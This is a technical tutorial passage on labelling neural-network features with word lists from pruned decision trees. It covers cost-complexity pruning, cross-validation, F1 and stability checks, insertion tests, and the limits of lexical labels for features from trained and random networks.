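The simplest way to keep a tree small is to stop its growth early. *sklearn.tree.DecisionTreeClassifier*, the tree-fitting program in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, offers several limits for this. All are off by default, so the program keeps splitting until every leaf is pure. The table below shows the effect of four of these limits on the football tree from the previous section, whose list was *goal, league, not career*, assuming that no other word replaces one that a limit excludes.

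| Limit | Effect | Setting that removes "career" | Remaining list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum depth | Caps the questions on any path | 1 | goal |
| Maximum leaves | Caps the leaves and adds the most useful questions first | 3 | goal, league |
| Minimum texts per leaf | Rejects a question that leaves too few texts on either side | 6 | goal, league |
| Minimum impurity decrease | Rejects a question that reduces impurity too little | just above 0.0088 | goal, league |

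The scikit-learn user guide suggests starting with a depth of three and at least five texts per leaf, and notes that each extra level doubles the number of texts needed to fill the tree. Exactly five of the texts with "goal" also contain "career", so a leaf for texts with both words just meets the five-text minimum.

For word lists, the maximum number of leaves is the most useful of these limits. A tree with *L* leaves has *L* − 1 questions, so a tree with eight leaves uses at most seven words. Depth controls the length of the list much less precisely, because trees over words tend to be lopsided.

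### One-sided trees and questions about sets of words

A tree of depth *d* reaches its maximum of 2ᵈ − 1 different words only if every branch keeps splitting until depth *d*. Most words occur in few texts, so most texts go down the "absent" branch. In the football example, 940 of the 1,000 texts do so at the first split. If the tree splits only the "absent" branch, it becomes a chain with one word per level, so depth *d* gives *d* words. A depth limit of four could therefore produce a list of four words or 15.

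Guillame-Bert, Bruch and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Text with Decision Forests using Categorical-Set Splits*, found such trees when they trained random forests on short texts such as film reviews. With one-word questions, the trees for one set of film reviews had an average depth of 20.5 and 815 nodes. Their balance, measured as the base-2 logarithm of the number of nodes, divided by the average depth, was 0.47, compared with 1 for a fully balanced tree. The set-up probably made the problem worse, because each node could use only a random sample of about 70 of the 5,000 words, and often the sample contained no strong one. A single tree that searches the whole vocabulary should find better words, though most of those will still be absent from most texts.

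A one-sided tree can still be an acceptable label. It reads as "active if 'goal' occurs, otherwise active if 'league' occurs", and so on, which is easier to follow than a tree with many branches. Its main drawback is that it leaves out negative words like "career", which appear only when the tree splits a "present" branch.

Guillame-Bert and colleagues propose testing whether a text contains any word from a set. To build the set, the program draws a random part of the vocabulary, picks the word that best separates the texts, then keeps adding the word that most improves the separation until no word improves it. In the football example, the single question "does 'goal' or 'league' occur?" reduces impurity by 0.128, almost as much as the separate questions about "goal" and "league" combined (0.129).

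On the film reviews, set questions cut the average depth to 11.5 and raised the area under the curve from 0.742 to 0.842. This score is the probability that the forest ranks a random positive text above a random negative one. But on another dataset, the Stanford sentiment treebank, set questions produced larger trees, with 3,499 nodes compared with 1,642 for one-word questions. With boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, one-word questions did nearly as well as sets, scoring 0.835 on the film reviews.

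Sets are useful for labelling because they group words that have the same function. But only the score on the training texts limits a set's length, so one question can hold dozens of words. Guillame-Bert and colleagues say that their method tends to overfit, and they leave open how to interpret the sets. Anyone who uses set questions for labels should cap the number of words in each set, or count every word in the size penalty.

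*Exploiting random projections and sparsity with random forests and gradient boosting methods* (2017) gives the same explanation for lopsided trees and proposes merging several word columns into one, for instance with a random "or". This could balance the tree, but a merged column meaning "'goal' or 'inflation'" would be useless in a label.

### Cost-complexity pruning

The alternative to stopping early is to grow a large tree and cut it back. Cost-complexity pruning looks for the subtree *T* with the lowest value of

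$$R_\alpha(T) = R(T) + \alpha\,|T|$$

where *R*(*T*) is the tree's error or impurity, |*T*| is its number of leaves and α is the price of a leaf. Each question adds one leaf, so for word lists α is roughly the price of a word.

The program finds the subtree by repeatedly removing the branch that earns least per leaf. If *t* is the node where a branch starts and *T*ₜ is the branch, its value per extra leaf is

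$$\alpha_{\text{eff}}(t) = \frac{R(t) - R(T_t)}{|T_t| - 1}$$

where *R*(*t*) is the error or impurity that would remain if *t* were a leaf. The program removes every branch whose value is below α, starting with the weakest. As α rises, each new tree is a part of the previous one, so the words only ever leave the list.

For the football tree, with impurity as *R*, the sequence is:

| α | Word list | Precision | Recall |
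|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0088 | goal, league, not career | 0.905 | 0.86 |
| 0.0088 to 0.0471 | goal, league | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.0471 to 0.0817 | goal | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Above 0.0817 | (empty) | – | 0 |

Traditionally, *R* is the share of texts that the tree misclassifies, but scikit-learn uses the weighted impurity of the leaves. The difference matters for rare features. *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines* (Therneau and Atkinson, 2023), a guide to a tree-fitting package for the language R, gives an example in which 80% of cases belong to one class. Splitting them into one group with 54% in that class and another with 100% is informative, but it doesn't reduce the number of errors, because the tree predicts the same class for both groups.

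This is very common with features that are active on few texts. In the previous section, "team" occurred in 70 active and 80 inactive texts, and the tree predicts "inactive" with or without the word. Pruning by error therefore gives "team" no value, although a text with "team" is 13 times more likely to be active. Impurity is usually the better choice for *R*, but it can leave words in the list that never change a yes-or-no prediction. If the label is meant for such predictions, it makes sense to merge neighbouring leaves that predict the same thing.

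### Whether to keep a negative word

Raising α just above 0.0088 removes "career" and increases false alarms from 9 to 14. Recall stays at 0.86 because none of the five texts with both words is active.

The case for removing the word is that it affects only five texts in a thousand but makes up a third of the list. Readers are also more likely to misunderstand it than the other words, because the tree tests for it only when "goal" is present.

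However, "career" is unlikely to be there by chance. Only 6 of the 60 texts with "goal" are inactive, and the probability that five texts drawn at random from the 60 would all be inactive is about one in 900,000. Unlike the positive words, "career" also shows that the feature responds to goals in football rather than goals in life. We would keep it, but write the list as *goal (without career), league* so that readers can see which word it qualifies.

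### Pruning the vocabulary

Even a small tree can produce an unhelpful word list if the words are too general. Grari and colleagues found this when they compared word trees with their own method, ACT. The word trees used TF-IDF scores, which rise with a word's frequency in a text and fall with the number of texts that contain it. They often split on generic words such as "our" and "any", which explain little to a reader. In ACT, a language model writes each question and revises it after seeing which texts the question sorted wrongly. One of ACT's questions for the tuberculosis data was "Does this example show evidence of coughing up blood?"

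TF-IDF weighting does little to prevent this, because it multiplies a common word's whole column by a small number, and the tree can lower its cut-off to match.

The word trees were sometimes more accurate than ACT. On the small balanced version of the tuberculosis data, with 600 training texts, the best word tree scored 78.8%, while ACT averaged 72.8% across four language models. On film reviews, the word tree scored 66.8% and ACT scored 95.1%. This may be because symptoms have fairly fixed names, while opinions about films depend more on context and phrasing.

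Using a stop-word list to remove generic words such as "the", "our" and "any" from the table is risky for labelling, because a generic word may be exactly what the feature responds to. Typical stop-word lists contain both "if" and "then", for example, so using one would hide the rule that Friedman and colleagues found for those two words. It is safer to fit the tree both with and without stop words. If removing them hardly changes the predictions on unseen texts, the shorter vocabulary gives a better label, but if the predictions get much worse, the generic words probably belong in the label.

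A generic word may also be in the tree only because it is more likely to occur in long texts. A simple check is to cut all the texts to the same length before building the table.

Rare words cause a different problem, because some will match the feature by chance. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 texts are active and the table has 5,000 words unrelated to the feature, each occurring in three texts. We would expect about five of these words to occur only in active texts. If each occurred in five texts, we would expect only 0.05 such words. A minimum document frequency, which drops words that occur in too few texts, removes many of these false matches. Guillame-Bert and colleagues kept the 5,000 most frequent terms that appeared at least five times, counting only the training texts so that the test texts did not influence the vocabulary.

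The minimum number of texts per leaf already keeps some rare words out of the tree. If every leaf needs at least five texts, no question can use a word that occurs in only four. A document-frequency cut-off of five or less then makes the table smaller and the fitting faster but leaves the tree unchanged.

Merging inflected forms, such as "goal" and "goals", can keep pruning from removing a useful word. Suppose that half of the 60 texts with "goal" contained only "goals" instead, and that the share of active texts was the same in both halves. Each form would then reduce impurity by about 0.04, while the merged word would still reduce it by 0.08. With α at 0.05, pruning would remove the separate forms but keep the merged word. However, a stemmer, which merges forms automatically by stripping word endings by rule, may shorten "organization" to "organ", and a label containing "organ" would be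 seriously misleading.

### Choosing the settings by cross-validation

Cross-validation estimates how well trees of different sizes predict texts they weren't fitted to. Therneau and Atkinson describe the standard procedure for α:

1. Grow the full tree and find the values of α at which it loses a branch. Choose one typical α from each interval between them.
2. Divide the texts into ten groups. For each group, grow a tree on the other nine, prune it at every chosen α, and count its errors on the group left out.
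3. Add up the errors for each α, pick the best value, and prune the full tree with it.

The error often falls steeply as the tree grows, then stays almost flat over a wide range of sizes, so the size with the lowest error depends partly on chance. The one-standard-error rule therefore chooses the smallest tree whose error is within one standard error of the minimum.

Therneau and Atkinson illustrate this with an unreliable digital display. The tree has to identify a digit from seven lights, each of which is right 90% of the time, and the table also includes 17 lights that are on or off at random. With 200 examples, the full tree had 27 questions and used eight of the random lights. Only trees with at least 25 questions reached the lowest cross-validated error, which was 65 mistakes with a standard error of 6.6. A tree with nine questions made 70 mistakes, so the rule selects it. That tree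 uses none of the random lights. A presence table is a harder test because it can have thousands of irrelevant columns.

The rule suits labels because it favours short lists. *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022) notes that a simple model for description needs a stronger penalty than the model that predicts best. The paper traces the rule to 1984 work on regression trees, where it also made the trees more stable. In a simulation in *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019), the rule halved the size of the selected lasso models, which are linear models with many weights set to zero.

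The rule can also remove too much. *Local Epochs, Averaging, and Variable Selection in Federated Lasso* (2026) tested how well lasso models recovered the variables that mattered. In a baseline simulation, the rule raised one method's F1 score for recovering them from 0.268 to 0.496. But when the signal was weak, it selected a model with no variables in 98% of runs, which would be equivalent to giving a feature an empty word list.

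The rule is this severe partly because it treats the competing models as if they had been tested on different data. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026), a nuclear physics paper, found that the original rule substantially underestimated the number of resonances in its data, and that a version that accounted for the shared data did much better.

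Suppose, for example, that the football tree's cross-validated errors were the same as before, 23 with "career" and 28 without it. The standard error of 23 errors in 1,000 texts is about 4.7, which puts the cut-off at 27.7, just below the smaller tree's 28 errors. But the two trees disagree on only five texts, and the larger tree is right on all five. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2, so a difference of five is fairly strong evidence for "career".

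F1 is a better basis than accuracy for choosing a tree's settings when the feature is active on few texts. Grari and colleagues also fitted word trees to short profiles of bank customers, about 20% of whom had left the bank. The most accurate tree, at depth three, was right 80.7% of the time, but its F1 was only 4.5%, so it found almost none of the customers who left. At depth ten, accuracy fell to 77.6% and F1 rose to 11.6%. Most text features are rarer still, active on far fewer than 20% of texts.

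Whatever the measure, the final score can't come from the texts used to choose the settings. scikit-learn's *Post pruning decision trees with cost complexity pruning* shows an unpruned tree with 100% accuracy on its training data and 88% on its test data, then picks α = 0.015 because it gives the highest test accuracy. That is fine for a demonstration, but the accuracy at that α is slightly overstated, so a label's fidelity should be measured on a third set of texts.

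### Why one setting doesn't suit every feature

Using the same settings for all of the thousands of features saves time, because ten-fold cross-validation takes about 11 times as long as fitting one tree. But it puts rare features at a disadvantage. Suppose we add 9,000 inactive texts to the football example, none of which contains any of the three words. The words still predict the feature with the same precision and recall, but each one now reduces impurity by much less.

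| Word | Decrease with 1,000 texts | Decrease with 10,000 texts | Share of initial impurity, 1,000 texts | Share of initial impurity, 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal | 0.0817 | 0.0096 | 45% | 48% |
| league | 0.0471 | 0.0051 | 26% | 26% |
| career | 0.0088 | 0.0009 | 4.9% | 4.5% |

An α of 0.01 keeps the words *goal* and *league* in the first case and no words in the second. Setting α as a fraction of the impurity before any split fixes this, because shares of that impurity barely change between the two cases. The R package that Therneau and Atkinson describe does the same, but uses the error of the unsplit tree instead of its impurity.

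A minimum number of texts per leaf has a similar effect. If a feature is active on only ten texts in the sample, a minimum of 20 excludes every word that occurs only in those texts. The one-standard-error rule also prunes heavily in this case, because each of the ten groups contains about one active text, so the estimated error is very uncertain. The best remedy is to collect more active texts.

Broad features have the opposite difficulty, and a relative α doesn't solve it. For example, a feature might be active on 500 of 1,000 texts, where each of those 500 contains exactly one of 25 sports terms. Every term occurs in 20 texts, and none occurs in an inactive text. Together, the 25 terms predict the feature perfectly, but on average each accounts for only 4% of the initial impurity. A relative α of 5%, which would remove only "career" from the football list, would remove all 25 terms from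 this one.

A minimum impurity decrease can be even stricter, because it applies to each split separately. The first sports term reduces impurity by only 0.0102, so a minimum of 0.015 prevents the tree from splitting at all. Cost-complexity pruning with α at 0.015 keeps all 25 terms, because it evaluates the branch as a whole and the later splits reduce impurity more than the first.

Neither an empty list nor a list of 25 words is a good label for this feature. A limit of eight leaves would give seven of the 25 words, with perfect precision and 28% recall. Printing the recall beside the list would show readers that the seven words are only examples from a much larger group.

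## How reliable the word list is

It helps to check three properties of a word list separately. Fidelity is how well the tree predicts activations on new texts. Stability is whether a tree trained on a different sample would split on the same words. The third is whether the words cause the activation. A tree could predict a football feature well, and split on "stadium" in every sample, even if the feature does not respond to that word.

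### Measuring fidelity

On a set of test texts, let *TP* be the number of active texts that the tree correctly predicts, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of active texts it misses. The standard measures are:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

If the football tree keeps its precision of 0.905 and its recall of 0.86 on new texts, its F1 is 0.88.

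F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, while accuracy can stay high if the feature is rare. The table shows four labels for a feature that is active on 10 of 10,000 texts.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches exactly the 10 active texts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Too narrow: matches 5 of the active texts | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 99.95% |
| Too broad: matches all 10 and 10 inactive texts | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 99.90% |
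| Matches nothing | – | 0 | 0 | 99.90% |

By accuracy, the label that is too broad is no better than an empty one.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested the measures themselves. They took correct labels for neurons in image and language models and removed half of the positive labels at random or doubled their number by adding random inputs. A useful measure should give the damaged labels a lower score. Accuracy fell noticeably for only 24% of neurons when labels were missing and for 70% when there were extra ones. For F1, the figures were 94% and 99.8%. Recall never fell when there were extra labels, and precision often did not fall when labels were missing, so neither is enough alone. Only five of the 18 measures passed both tests, including F1, intersection over union and correlation.

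Correlation passed only when the test inputs were sampled at random. When half of them were chosen for having the highest activations, it detected extra labels for only 60% of neurons, because such a sample contains few of the inputs that a broad label gets wrong. This is another reason to keep the natural proportions of active and inactive texts in the test set.

For a tree that predicts raw activations, the usual measure is explained variance:

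$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat{a}_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}$$

Here *a*ᵢ is the activation on test text *i*, *â*ᵢ is the tree's prediction and *ā* is the mean activation. A perfect tree scores 1, and a tree that does no better than predicting the mean scores 0. The score can be negative on new texts.

A few high activations can dominate *R*², just as they can dominate the choice of words. In the earlier example where only the five most active texts contained "penalty", a tree that splits only on that word explains 85% of the variance but finds just 5% of the active texts. F1 at a stated threshold is therefore worth reporting alongside *R*².

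### What to compare the score with

If a feature is active on a share *p* of the texts, a label that predicts activity for every text has an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*). This is 0.18 for the football feature but 0.67 for a feature active on half of all texts. An F1 of 0.7 is therefore good for a rare feature but poor for a common one.

The best single word, "goal", has an F1 of 0.675, compared with 0.88 for the full list, so adding "league" and "career" improves the label considerably.

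Sometimes the extra items add very little. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for readable rules in DNA and RNA by fitting trees and other simple models to tables that record, for example, how often a short string of bases occurs in each sequence. In one task, separating two kinds of site in mouse DNA, the best model with ten properties had an area under the curve of 0.87, while one property alone, how often the base C is followed by G, reached 0.84.

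Comparison with other models can also show that a low score is better than it seems. In another task, a model with ten properties explained only 17% of the variance. But a model that used only the overall proportions of the bases explained 0.3%, and a much more complicated model with every candidate property explained 19.8%. The ten-property model therefore explained most of the variance that could be predicted from the candidate properties. For texts, a similar minimal baseline would use only the length of each text.

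Saveliev and colleagues also fit every model a second time to shuffled labels. For a word tree, this means shuffling the activations among the texts and growing a tree with the same settings. The shuffled tree may still produce a list, and readers can find a theme in almost any five words. If the real tree's F1 on new texts is no higher than the scores of, say, 20 shuffled trees, there is no evidence that the list describes the feature. This check matters most for rare features, because with only ten active texts in the test set, one lucky prediction raises recall by ten percentage points.

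The opposite check is to plant a pattern and see whether the method finds it. Saveliev and colleagues generate artificial labels from five known properties and confirm that those five rank highest. For word lists, we could invent a feature that is usually active when "goal" or "league" occurs and check that the tree returns those two words. If it doesn't, an empty list for a real feature may only mean that there are too few texts.

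### Words that can replace each other

A tree needs only one of two words that occur in the same texts, so the other may not appear in the list. Suppose "match" also occurs in 60 of the 1,000 texts, 53 of them active. Splitting on "match" at the root would reduce impurity by 0.078, compared with 0.082 for "goal", so the tree starts with "goal". If one active text that contains "goal" but not "match" were replaced with one that contains "match" but not "goal", the reductions would be 0.0801 for "match" and 0.0799 for "goal", and the tree would start with "match".

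This also changes the questions further down. If the five texts about career goals don't contain "match", they now go down the "absent" branch. Nearly all texts there are inactive, so splitting on "career" would correct almost no predictions, and the word drops out of the list. "Goal" may drop out too, because most texts that contain it also contain "match". The list could change from *goal, league, not career* to *match, league* even though only one of the 1,000 texts is different. Both trees may predict new texts about equally well, in which case their fidelity scores would not reveal that the list is unstable.

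The tool in *Token Signatures of Code* lets users find such hidden words by removing a token and retraining the tree. In one comparison, the token "exist_ok" occurred in 21,922 of 22,000 programs by GPT-5.2 and in 20 of 22,000 by GPT-4o, so it separated the two sets almost perfectly. When the researchers removed it, another token, "tr_idx", accounted for 91% of the new tree's decrease in impurity. The first tree had given little indication that "tr_idx" also separated the sets well.

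The tool can repeat this until it has removed all 500 tokens in the table. At each step it records how far the tree's accuracy is from 50%, the rate expected from guessing, and adds up the differences. The total was 192.5 out of a possible 250 for programs by GPT-4o and programs by GPT-5.2, compared with 1.1 for two sets of programs both by GPT-4o.

For a feature, we would measure F1 instead of accuracy. If F1 drops sharply when we remove "goal", no other word in the table can replace it. If F1 barely changes, the label should include the replacement, for example as *goal (or match), league*.

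### Repeating the selection on random halves of the data

Removing words shows which ones can replace each other, but not how often each would appear in the tree. To measure this, Saveliev and colleagues split their data into two random halves 50 times and repeat the whole selection on each of the 100 halves. A property's stability is the share of halves in which the final model includes it. For a word tree, each repetition should include pruning, which also affects which words remain.

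The method comes with a limit on how many words get through by luck. Suppose the table has *p* words, a tree selects *q* of them on average, and we keep the words selected in at least a share τ of the halves, with τ above one half. Call a word a chance word if its probability of selection in a random half is at most *q*/*p*, the rate for picking words at random. Then:

$$\text{expected number of chance words kept} \le \frac{q^2}{(2\tau - 1)\,p}$$

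With 2,000 words, seven-word lists and τ = 0.8, the limit is 49/1,200, or about 0.04 chance words. It covers only words that a tree would select in at most 0.35% of halves. It does not protect against a word that is common in football reports but unrelated to why the feature is active.

Words that can replace each other make the word list look less stable than it is. If half of the trees use "goal" and the other half use "match", each word has a stability of 50% even though every tree uses one of them. Saveliev and colleagues therefore group properties whose rank correlation, positive or negative, is at least 0.8 in size, and count a group as selected when any member is. This cut-off is strict for words, since two words that each occur in 60 of 1,000 texts would have to occur together in at least 49. Many words that can partly replace each other would fall short, so a lower cut-off may suit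 text better.

Words with few examples also get low stability scores. Only five texts show that "career" matters, and a random half of the data contains all five about 3% of the time. If every leaf must hold at least five texts, the stability of "career" can't exceed about 3%, although the evidence for it in the full data is strong. Lowering the minimum to two texts for the half-size samples raises this ceiling to about 81%. Low stability can therefore mean that a word is on the list by chance, that another word can replace it, or that the sample contains too few examples of it.

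Some trees predict better than chance even though none of their words are stable. In the mouse DNA task, models that could use only the base at each position had an area under the curve of 0.64, but none of the positions was stable. We can learn little about the feature from such a list, because another sample would give a different one.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. For the 6,144 features in the news classifier that Kerrigan and colleagues studied, 100 repetitions would mean fitting 614,400 trees, so it is more practical to check stability only for features that someone plans to use. The halves also come from the same collection, so a word that is stable in news articles can still be useless elsewhere.

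### Forests

In a random forest, each tree is trained on a different random resample of the texts, and each question can use only a random subset of the vocabulary. Replacing one text might change a few trees but has little effect on the average across trees. "Goal" and "match" would both appear in the forest, because some questions can use one word but not the other.

However, a forest doesn't give a short list. If it has 500 trees with seven questions each, it contains 3,500 questions. We can rank the words by their average contribution, but the ranking has no natural cutoff and doesn't show how the words combine. A word may also be positive in some trees and negative in others.

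A forest is more useful for estimating how well the vocabulary can predict the feature. Saveliev and colleagues use boosted trees this way, without trying to interpret them. If a forest scores much higher than the single tree, the tree's word list is missing useful words or combinations. If both score badly, the word-occurrence table probably lacks the right information, as Zhang found for most of the Othello features that a single tree could not predict. A good compromise for labelling is to keep the single tree and print each word's stability next to the word.

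### From good predictions to meaning

Even if a tree has a high F1 and its words are stable, concluding that the feature means those words requires three further assumptions.

The first is that the test texts resemble the texts we care about. Test texts usually come from the same collection as the texts used to grow the tree, so a high score for "goal" on news articles doesn't show that the word will work on office emails, where it will often refer to targets. In *Token Signatures of Code*, for example, the token "print" separated programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 from those by another model, o3, because Claude used it much more often. When the researchers added a request for minimal output to Claude's prompt, "print" no longer appeared in the top three levels of the tree, although the new programs were still almost perfectly distinguishable from o3's. The best check is to measure fidelity again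 on texts from the intended setting.

We also have to assume that the words aren't stand-ins for a topic or some other property. "League" may be in the list because it is common in articles about football, while the feature is active on the names of players. In the comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 nearly always included a command that creates a folder, and "exist_ok", an option in such commands, stood in for that habit. The commands themselves, "makedirs" and "mkdir", each occurred in only some of the programs. "Exist_ok" occurred with both, so it was a better single clue than either.

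A word that is selected consistently may still be only a stand-in for the topic, because a word that always accompanies the topic will be selected every time. Saveliev and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't fully settle whether a word is a stand-in. It helps to look at texts that contain the topic without the word or the word without the topic, such as football reports without "league" and articles about the League of Nations. If the feature has a value for every token, we can also look at where it is active. In a model that reads from left to right, a feature that is never active on or after the word "league" can't be responding to it.

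The last assumption is that the network responds to the words themselves. Comparing existing texts can't fully establish this, because they differ in many ways at once. The direct test is to change a word, run the network again and see whether the activation changes.

### Deleting, inserting and replacing words

The table shows what we would expect from a feature that responds to the word "goal" and from one that responds to football as a topic.

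| Change | If the feature responds to the word | If it responds to the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "goal" from a match report | Activation falls | Little change |
| Insert "goal" into a weather report | Activation rises | Little change |
| Replace "goal" with "equaliser" in a match report | Activation falls | Little change |
| Replace "goal" with "target" in an article about careers | Activation falls | Inactive before and after |

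Many features will fall between these two columns. For example, inserting "goal" may raise the activation in a report on another sport but not in a weather report.

Deletion is the hardest of these tests to interpret. In the earlier headline about Reyes, deleting "31" would lower the sports-statistics feature's maximum from 3.5 to 2.1 if the other activations stayed the same. But this would happen even if the feature was active on "31" only because of the words around it. Conversely, deleting "goal" may have no effect only because "league" is still in the text. Deletion can also leave an ungrammatical sentence, on which the network may behave unusually.

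Replacement avoids some of these problems because the text stays the same length and can remain grammatical. Each test also needs a control, such as replacing an unlisted word in the same text. Saveliev and colleagues give a biological example. Their models suggested that the base G helps cause pausing in the enzyme that copies genes. In an experiment in human cells, researchers inserted a stretch of DNA without any G into a gene, and the pausing almost disappeared there. When they inserted the same stretch the other way round, which restored the Gs, the pausing returned. This control shows that the insertion itself did not stop the pausing.

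Negative words need their own test. "Career" may lower the activation, or it may only indicate that "goal" has its other meaning. Adding a sentence about a player's career to a match report would help separate the two explanations. If the activation stays high, "career" doesn't suppress the feature and is useful only for prediction.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran insertion tests on a large scale. They examined features that other researchers might label "reasoning" because the features are much more active on worked solutions than on ordinary web text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features with the largest difference. They found the tokens on which each feature was most active, inserted a few of them into ordinary text, and measured the change in the feature's maximum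 activation.

They expressed the change as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two means divided by the typical spread of the activations:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{inserted}} - \bar{a}_{\text{original}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features had at least a small effect (*d* ≥ 0.2). In the main experiments, 23% to 66% had a large effect (*d* ≥ 0.8). Many supposed reasoning features therefore respond to particular words, and a word list would describe them better than the label "reasoning".

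These percentages probably overstate how far words alone control the features, because Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting tokens and classified each feature by the strongest result. A large *d* also doesn't mean that the tokens usually activate the feature. If a feature is inactive on all the original texts and the insertion raises its activation to 1 on only a quarter of them, *d* is 0.82, which is a large effect. For a word list, the share of texts on which the insertion activates the feature is easier to interpret than *d*.

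Insertion had little effect on the other 10% to 55% of features. Ma and colleagues tested 248 of these using a language model, Gemini 3 Pro. It guessed what each feature responds to and wrote texts to disprove the "reasoning" label. Some texts contained no reasoning but were meant to activate the feature, while others paraphrased a worked solution and were meant to leave it inactive. The model produced counterexamples of both kinds, and none of the 248 features qualified as a reasoning feature. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

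A few counterexamples show that a label isn't exactly right, but not how often it is wrong. Writing counterexamples would still be a good way to test a word list. Someone could write texts that use the listed words in unusual settings, and paraphrase texts that activate the feature so that they avoid all of those words. The paraphrases are especially useful because they can reveal that the feature responds to a meaning the listed words happen to express.

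### Features from untrained networks

A word list can pass all of these tests and still describe something that the network never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues had instead fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values.

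The experiments used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Heap and colleagues compared each trained model with three random versions:

- the model as it was before any training
- a model with every weight replaced by a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained vectors for individual tokens left in place

They also included a control in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token occurred, so it couldn't recognise a word such as "papers" from one occurrence to the next.

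Each autoencoder learned from 100 million tokens, had 64 times as many features as the model's vectors had dimensions, and used 32 features per token. The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature, then used that description to judge whether tokens marked in other texts had activated the feature.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference earlier, in a single-layer model. The problem therefore seems to be worse in larger models, although Heap and colleagues tested only one model family.

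The control suggests why random networks do so well. As long as a token always enters the network as the same vector, it can still be recognisable after passing through random layers, and the autoencoder can learn a feature for it. One feature from an untrained model was active on "trainers" whether the word meant tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes.

A decision tree would probably label this feature *trainers*, with an F1 close to 1. The word would be stable, and inserting it into other texts would activate the feature. The label would be correct, but the feature would show only that the network can distinguish tokens, which it could do before training. The features easiest to label with a word list may therefore be the least informative about what a network has learned.

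Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Features from random models tended to be active on one or a few tokens at every layer. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some features were active on many different tokens but still had accurate descriptions. Random models had few such features, because the more tokens one of their features was active on, the worse its description tended to be.

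As a further baseline for word lists, we could fit trees with the same settings to features from the trained network and from a randomised copy, then compare F1 scores among lists of the same length. If one-word lists score equally well for both networks, their high scores are not evidence of learning. A list such as *goal, league, striker, penalty* would be more interesting if features with lists of that length were predictable in the trained network but not in the random one.

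## Which features a word list can describe

Word lists suit lexical features, whose activation depends mainly on which words occur in the text. Other features depend on how words are combined, which sense of a word is used, or something other than words, such as position. A tree usually returns a list for those features too, and readers can't tell from the list alone that it is a poor description.

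### The same list from different trees

As the football example showed, a list hides the order of a tree's questions, and without signs it would also hide which words count against the feature. The worst loss, though, is how the words combine. Here are trees for two invented features, one active on company news and the other on news about Apple's share price:

```
Company news
Does "apple" occur?
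├─ yes: active
└─ no:  does "shares" occur?
        ├─ yes: active
        └─ no:  inactive

Apple's share price
Does "apple" occur?
├─ yes: does "shares" occur?
│       ├─ yes: active
│       └─ no:  inactive
└─ no:  inactive
```

Both trees give the same list, *apple, shares*, with both words positive. Suppose each word occurs in 50 of 1,000 texts and ten texts contain both. The company-news tree predicts activity on 90 texts and the share-price tree on only ten. A reader who takes "or" for "and" would miss 80 of the 90 texts, and a reader who makes the opposite mistake would wrongly expect activity on 80 texts.

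Writing *apple or shares* and *apple and shares* avoids the problem with almost no drawback. For a tree with more than three or four words, printing the whole rule is clearer.

### Words that matter only in context

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) discusses a feature, found by Bills and colleagues in 2023, that is active on "stop" in "don't stop" or "can't stop". A description that covered every "stop" still got a high score, because the scoring method mainly rewarded recall. A 2024 post on automatic labelling by the research group EleutherAI uses a version of this example with "don't" and "won't" to show that a label can be too broad ("stop") or too narrow ("stop after don't").

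A tree over word occurrences makes a different mistake. Suppose 40 of 1,000 texts contain "stop", which follows "don't" in eight of them and "won't" in four. Ten of the other 28 contain one of the contractions elsewhere. The tree would split on "stop", then "don't", then "won't", and predict activity on all 22 texts that contain "stop" and a contraction. Its recall would be 100% and its precision 55%. Precision would be worse in longer texts, since they are more likely to contain "don't" somewhere.

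The list would be *stop, don't, won't*. Readers could easily mistake these words for three separate triggers, but neither contraction activates the feature by itself. If pruning leaves only "stop", the tree predicts that the feature is never active, because the feature is active in only 30% of the texts that contain the word. Using one row per sentence instead of one per text would remove many of the false alarms, and rules that include word order would remove nearly all of them.

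A word with two senses causes a similar problem. Suppose a feature is active on "space" when it means outer space. A tree might split on "space" and then rule out other uses, giving *space, not parking, not office*. The negative words exclude only some of the other uses, so the tree will still be wrong about "the space between his teeth". Or the tree might start with "astronauts" and "orbit" and never use "space". A reader of that list would think the feature is for a topic, when it is active on one sense of one word.

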